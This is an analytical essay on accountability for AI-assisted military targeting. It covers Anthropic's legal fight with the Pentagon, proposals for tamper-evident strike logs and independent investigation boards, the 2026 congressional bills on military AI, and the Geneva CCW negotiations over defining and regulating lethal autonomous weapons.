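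The Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one and that the majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

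Crootof finds the company's warning credible because contractors normally have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. If one says publicly that its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the buyer should take that seriously. The Pentagon's concern is also reasonable, because an army can't easily plan operations when a supplier might object to a lawful mission during a war. That is a reason to choose another supplier, but it hardly justifies labeling the company a security risk.

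Terms of use have limited power. Anthropic's conditions on weapons would not have applied to targets that a person approved, as in Minab. The military can also turn to a competitor. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven Smart System during the Iran war. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the declaration credited this work with helping to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. The declaration became public only because of a lawsuit against xAI.

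A supplier could more usefully require its customer to keep complete logs and report suspected errors. This might preserve evidence, though it wouldn't stop a determined government. The supplier would have no better access to a strike site than anyone else.

### Logs, outside investigators and pauses

A log is useful only if the army keeps it until an investigator asks for it. For a strike that used AI, the army would have to keep the record of what the reviewer saw, the settings in force at the time, and a copy of the software. Scharf and Bazzy point out that if a system has changed since the strike, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked.

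The army could keep the log secret and still let investigators detect changes to it. On the day of the strike, it would keep the file but send a court or an inspector general the file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. If investigators later opened the file and calculated a different hash, they would know that someone had changed it. They could do this without access to the site, but the log would help only with questions about the decision. For example, even a perfect log of the van strike at Barisha would not have contained the receipts from the olive press.

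Crootof suggests that armies learn from high-risk industries. Of these, aviation has the best-developed system of investigation. Under international rules, a body independent of the airline and the regulator investigates air accidents, solely to prevent future ones. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts but do not write the report. Witnesses speak more freely because the investigators can't punish them. Prosecutors run a separate inquiry if they suspect a crime.

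When the US Air Force loses a plane, one board investigates for safety and keeps witnesses' statements confidential, while another writes a public report. A similar safety board for strikes could tell commanders within weeks what to fix, as it might have done with the interviews from the Minab inquiry, while a separate inquiry dealt with blame. Neither should answer to the command that carried out the strike.

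Air investigators rely heavily on wreckage, which a foreign army can rarely collect from enemy territory. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, fighting kept Dutch investigators from recovering wreckage for months. They still identified the weapon as a Buk missile in a report 15 months after the crash, and after a separate criminal investigation, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022. But the Dutch had a passenger list and eventually got much of the wreckage. A board investigating a strike on a house in Somalia would need authority to take testimony by phone and to use evidence from local groups, which American reviewers have often ignored.

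Aviation regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type while they look for a fault. After two crashes killed 346 people, they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the United States kept it out of service for 20 months. An army would not stop a war for that long, but it could pause one kind of strike. After Minab, the United States could have suspended attacks on fixed sites with outdated database entries until analysts had checked each entry against a recent image. If 300 such targets remained and each check took ten minutes, seven analysts could have finished within one eight-hour shift.

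A pause in strikes has to start before anyone has proved what happened. If it depended on the military's own confirmation, a force with nobody at the site could keep striking for months. A credible outside report of many civilian deaths should be enough to start the pause. An enemy might invent a massacre to win a pause, so it should be short and cover only similar targets, which would leave the enemy little to gain from lying.

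### The bills in Congress

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security compares them with the House and Senate versions of the annual defense bill. Several of the bills would create records that an investigator could use.

| Proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Adam Schiff's bill | A commander legally accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and an archive of incidents and system failures |
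| Mark Kelly's bill | Records of targeting decisions |
| Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses, and extra human review of uncertain outputs |
| Elissa Slotkin's bill | Evidence that an autonomous weapon makes no more errors than a trained person, before the Pentagon can waive a ban on using it without human judgment |
| Senate defense bill | An archive of AI failures, and a clear human chain of command for any use of force |
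| House defense bill | A program for reporting AI incidents, and wider rules on AI that influences decisions to use force |

Naming an accountable commander before each attack would prevent what happened after Kabul, when so many people had contributed to the result that nobody answered for it. But unless the commander had the power to slow the pace or reject the software, the law would only determine in advance who takes the blame. Slotkin's condition is also sensible, but it depends on data on human error rates, which Bo says are lacking.

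The House bill's wider rules would matter most for decision support. The bill would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning. The analyst Bryan Clark called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The policy would then cover software that draws up a target list for people to approve, which is how AI has been used in most of the strikes that caused controversy.

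The archives of failures could miss strikes that harm civilians. Just Security notes that most of the Senate bills focus on technical failures, few specifically require reports of civilian harm, and none provides for investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to such harm. A program that accurately displays an outdated record has not failed technically. If Maven passed on the DIA's wrong entry for the school in Minab, an archive might omit the strike. All of these records would also come from inside the military, so they could be collected without access to the site, but they would contain little about the people who died there.

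The bills also do not limit the pace of attacks. At a hearing in Washington on September 16, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets of American and Israeli attacks in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. A law could set a minimum review time for each target or cap the number that one reviewer may approve in a shift. The military would object, but compliance with either rule would be easy to check against the logs.

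The provisions in the table come from versions of the defense bill written before the two chambers negotiated the combined text released on December 8. Congress can also question officials without passing a law. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its safeguards for civilians. From January, Democrats will be able to put such questions to witnesses under oath. They could begin by asking how old the data behind each target in Iran was, and who decided it was recent enough.

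## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, to November 2026

An act of Congress would bind only American forces. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on the outline of a possible instrument, but in November they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The outline appears to exclude most of the controversial AI-enabled strikes, because a person approved those targets.

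### A convention with 128 vetoes

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Five protocols contain its rules on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and each member chooses which ones to join. Members adopt new protocols by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects, so one state can block a protocol that the other 127 want. One state can also block procedural decisions. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia threw the November conference into disarray on its first day by blocking the agenda.

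The consensus rule is meant to bring the largest military powers into the talks. They are more willing to join talks that they can stop, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little if they ignored it. The rule also limits any agreement to what the least willing state will accept.

After two years of informal meetings, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in 2016. The group agreed on guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument," without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026),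 42 states said in September 2025 that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system."

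Before the group adopted this wording, the chair put an interpretation on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that what matters is what a system can do, and that the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose but had not adopted them. Under this interpretation, a Patriot battery with an auto-fire mode would count even while its crew used the manual mode.

The chair also distinguished between targets that people choose and targets that the weapon chooses. If the attackers pick a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets, even if the weapon then attacks each vehicle in it. If they set the weapon to search for a class of vehicle, the weapon chooses the targets. A drone in Ukraine that can only follow the truck its pilot marked would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, while one that can look for another truck after losing the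 first would fall inside it, even on flights where it never does so.

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated." The chair said the new phrase, "operating together," means the same thing, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program somewhere else may assess it, and any of several weapons may attack it. Sari argues that the new wording can make it impossible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. Equipment that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could then need a legal review, and it is unclear whether the delegates intended this.

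### Why software that recommends targets falls outside

SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, concluded that the definition in the rolling text would not cover AI decision-support systems such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final wording also seems to exclude them. Lavender, one such system, scored a man as a likely militant, an officer approved him as a target, and a pilot attacked his house. The officer and the pilot both intervened between the scoring and the attack. The definition sets no minimum for how long or how carefully they must think, so even a 20-second check counts as an intervention.

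The July 2024 draft might have covered some of these cases because it also applied to weapon systems that need "only nominal human input after activation." The British advocacy group Article 36 supported this clause in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a way to close loopholes. The clause would not clearly have covered Lavender, which is a database with a scoring program, not a weapon. But a lawyer could have argued that Lavender, the tracking software and the aircraft together formed a weapon system with only nominal human input. The draft no longer included the clause by December 2025.

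Sari's reading of "operating together" offers another way to make that argument. If a network could send a target straight to a drone, and an officer had to click "approve" only because the army's rules required it, the network would be capable of attacking without anyone's intervention, so the capability test would cover it whatever the officer did. No public evidence shows that Lavender or Maven Smart System can do this.

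The American rules leave out the same software. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version, cited in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*) applies to weapon systems. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn 2016) quotes the directive's original definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator." The 2023 version uses only the word "operator" but defines it as a person. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, usually do not need this approval.

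The word "intended" makes the American test weaker than the one in Geneva. Suppose a manufacturer intends its drone to hit only the truck the pilot marked, but the software can switch to another vehicle. The manufacturer could argue that the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, but it would be autonomous under the chair's capability test. Neither test covers a program that produces a list of targets for people to approve. The House defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, but the Geneva definition contains nothing similar.

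The table applies the Geneva definition to well-known strikes, as far as public evidence allows.

| Attack | How the target was chosen | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Possibly by a Kargu-2 drone | Yes, if the drone worked as the UN panel described |
| Barisha, 2019 | Maven detected a van, and a commander ordered the attack | No |
| Kabul, 2021 | Analysts misread drone video | No |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Software nominated people and buildings, and officers approved them | No |
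| Kherson, from 2024 | Pilots picked victims on camera | No |
| Minab, 2026 | Officers relied on an outdated database entry, possibly displayed by AI software | No |

Only the Libyan attacks might be covered, and nobody has established that a Kargu-2 killed anyone there by itself.

A convention on weapons can reasonably leave out databases, and including them would have given 128 states more to disagree about. But the definition gives armies a reason to keep a human approval step even if the person approving has no time to find an error. An army that allowed 20 seconds per target for approval would be exempt from any rules agreed in Geneva, but would have to follow them if it removed the step.

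### What the draft requires of commanders

For the weapons it does cover, the draft would help to settle who should have known what. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it:

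- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Commanders restrict the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a human.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

These measures fit the hypothetical case of the drone that loses its radio link, then loses its truck, and hits a delivery van. Nobody could have deactivated the drone by radio, but someone could have set it beforehand to abort by itself. A commander who followed the list would have kept it away from the village or limited how long it could search. Under the draft, states should also test weapons in realistic simulations and make sure that the chain of command understands the results. Commanders could then no longer claim not to know the drone's error rate. The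 weakness of the list is that it is worded as what states "should" do, so it does not bind them.

Delegates disagreed over several words that affect how far investigators could hold anyone to account. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. Similar language had returned by July. On September 3 the chair acknowledged that some delegations disputed these terms, but kept them with added explanation.

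In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final session, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control." The chair and the Turkish delegate later spoke of "control and human judgment," which suggests that her proposal failed. A government could argue that "control" in this wording includes control by software.

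The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has larger objections. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could be used without risking attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The same risk was the main legal danger of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

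The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects that become targets only through their use, such as a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target only during the military trip, and software that recognizes buses cannot distinguish that trip from its civilian ones. An earlier draft restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, but the July version did not.

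The December draft's only line on automation bias is a request that states prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible." The draft does not mention testing reviewers, limiting their workload or measuring how many errors they catch. It also does not mention algorithm aversion. People are most exposed to automation bias when they review a machine's recommendations, as the officers using Lavender did, but the draft's definition excludes software that only makes recommendations. The line would still matter for someone who supervises an autonomous weapon and has a few seconds to override it.

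### Responsibility without a right to know

The December draft repeats a principle from 2019, that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines." In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March session, the international coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed its inclusion. The principle prevents people from shifting blame to a machine, but it does not determine which person should be held responsible. The draft also requires states to ensure individual accountability in line with their existing obligations, which adds no accountability for an officer whose honest mistake existing law does not punish.

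Its clause on investigations requires "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report possible violations of the law of war and to act on the results. The Pentagon already had such mechanisms when its reviewers apparently contacted none of the witnesses at Barisha, and when it published one page after Kabul. The duty also depends on the army noticing that something went wrong, and it may not notice if a drone's last image shows a military truck.

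The chair may have weakened the investigation clause further. At the September 3 meeting, he said he had reduced a paragraph near the end of the text to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, transcript, 2026). Judging by its position, this was probably the investigation clause. He also deleted a paragraph on making, buying and transferring weapons that armies cannot use lawfully. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the risks of transfers.

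The December draft does not entitle victims to compensation, or even to an answer. It does not require an army to preserve its logs, identify the dead or let outside investigators see its records, and it does not provide for anyone to visit a site the attacker has left. The changes the chair described in September added none of this. Even with those changes, the draft would have given the families of Luul Dahir Mohamed and Zemari Ahmadi no new rights if an autonomous weapon had carried out the strikes.

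The CCW could do better by building on its own Protocol V, adopted in 2003, which covers unexploded bombs and shells, including those left by a force that has withdrawn. A state that fired them into territory it does not control must help to clear them after the fighting, where feasible. It must also record where it used them, as far as practicable, and give that information to whoever controls the land, subject to its security interests. The United States and Russia have both joined the protocol. A similar clause on autonomous weapons could require the attacker to keep a record of each strike and hand over the time, place and intended target. A victim's family would then at least learn whose weapon it was. Governments would object that these records reveal more about their methods than a map of unexploded shells does, but the clause could let them withhold the software and still help the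 family.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Løvold reports that a proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

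Partway through the conference, the campaign announced its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states that support negotiating a binding instrument or are open to it. If all of them belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its members and would have won easily under majority voting.

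The text grew weaker in each round. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol," a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate." An hour and a half later, the draft no longer included the phrase and used "elaborate" in place of "negotiate."

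The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It must again proceed by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block it. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward," and the states now have a mandate to draft an instrument, not just elements of one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and complained that it delays a ban on weapons that target people. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies are already using "AI in the targeting cycle." The draft would not cover most of that use.

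### Does existing law suffice?

Russia and the United States both argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control.

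The argument is partly right. Russian pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson broke rules that nobody disputes, and the strike on the school in Minab very likely breached the existing duty to verify a target. Another treaty would not have made either attack more illegal. But nobody was able to enforce the law, and the Geneva draft does not provide a way to enforce it either. Russia's expectation of less harm resembles Heller's forecast that machines will misidentify fewer targets, and both lack supporting data.

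But existing law imposes a general duty to take feasible precautions, without specifying how long a drone may search after losing its target or whether its makers must test what it does next. The chair told Reuters, in a March report carried by ThePrint, that supporters of new rules also see a gap in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. New rules could narrow this gap by making specific people responsible for tests and limits, so that skipping them would itself be a breach.

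States do not agree on what existing law requires. Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, accepted the September report but recorded a long list of reservations. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it denied that the report's "must" clauses reflect settled customary law binding on every state. It also said the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. If a government thinks existing law is enough but will not agree to a common statement of it, an investigator has little to measure that government's conduct against.

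### Routes outside the convention

Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to work outside the Geneva talks. They could negotiate a treaty under the UN General Assembly, which has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and decides by majority vote. The Assembly's 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons makes any state that has joined it and has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping affected members care for victims. But no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise give victims strong rights against governments that never use such weapons.

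Voluntary declarations can attract more of the governments that use military AI. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including software that only recommends targets. It calls for governments to train users against automation bias and to make their systems auditable by their own defense personnel. Those auditors would work for the military whose strike they were examining, and the declaration gives nobody outside that military a right to see their findings.
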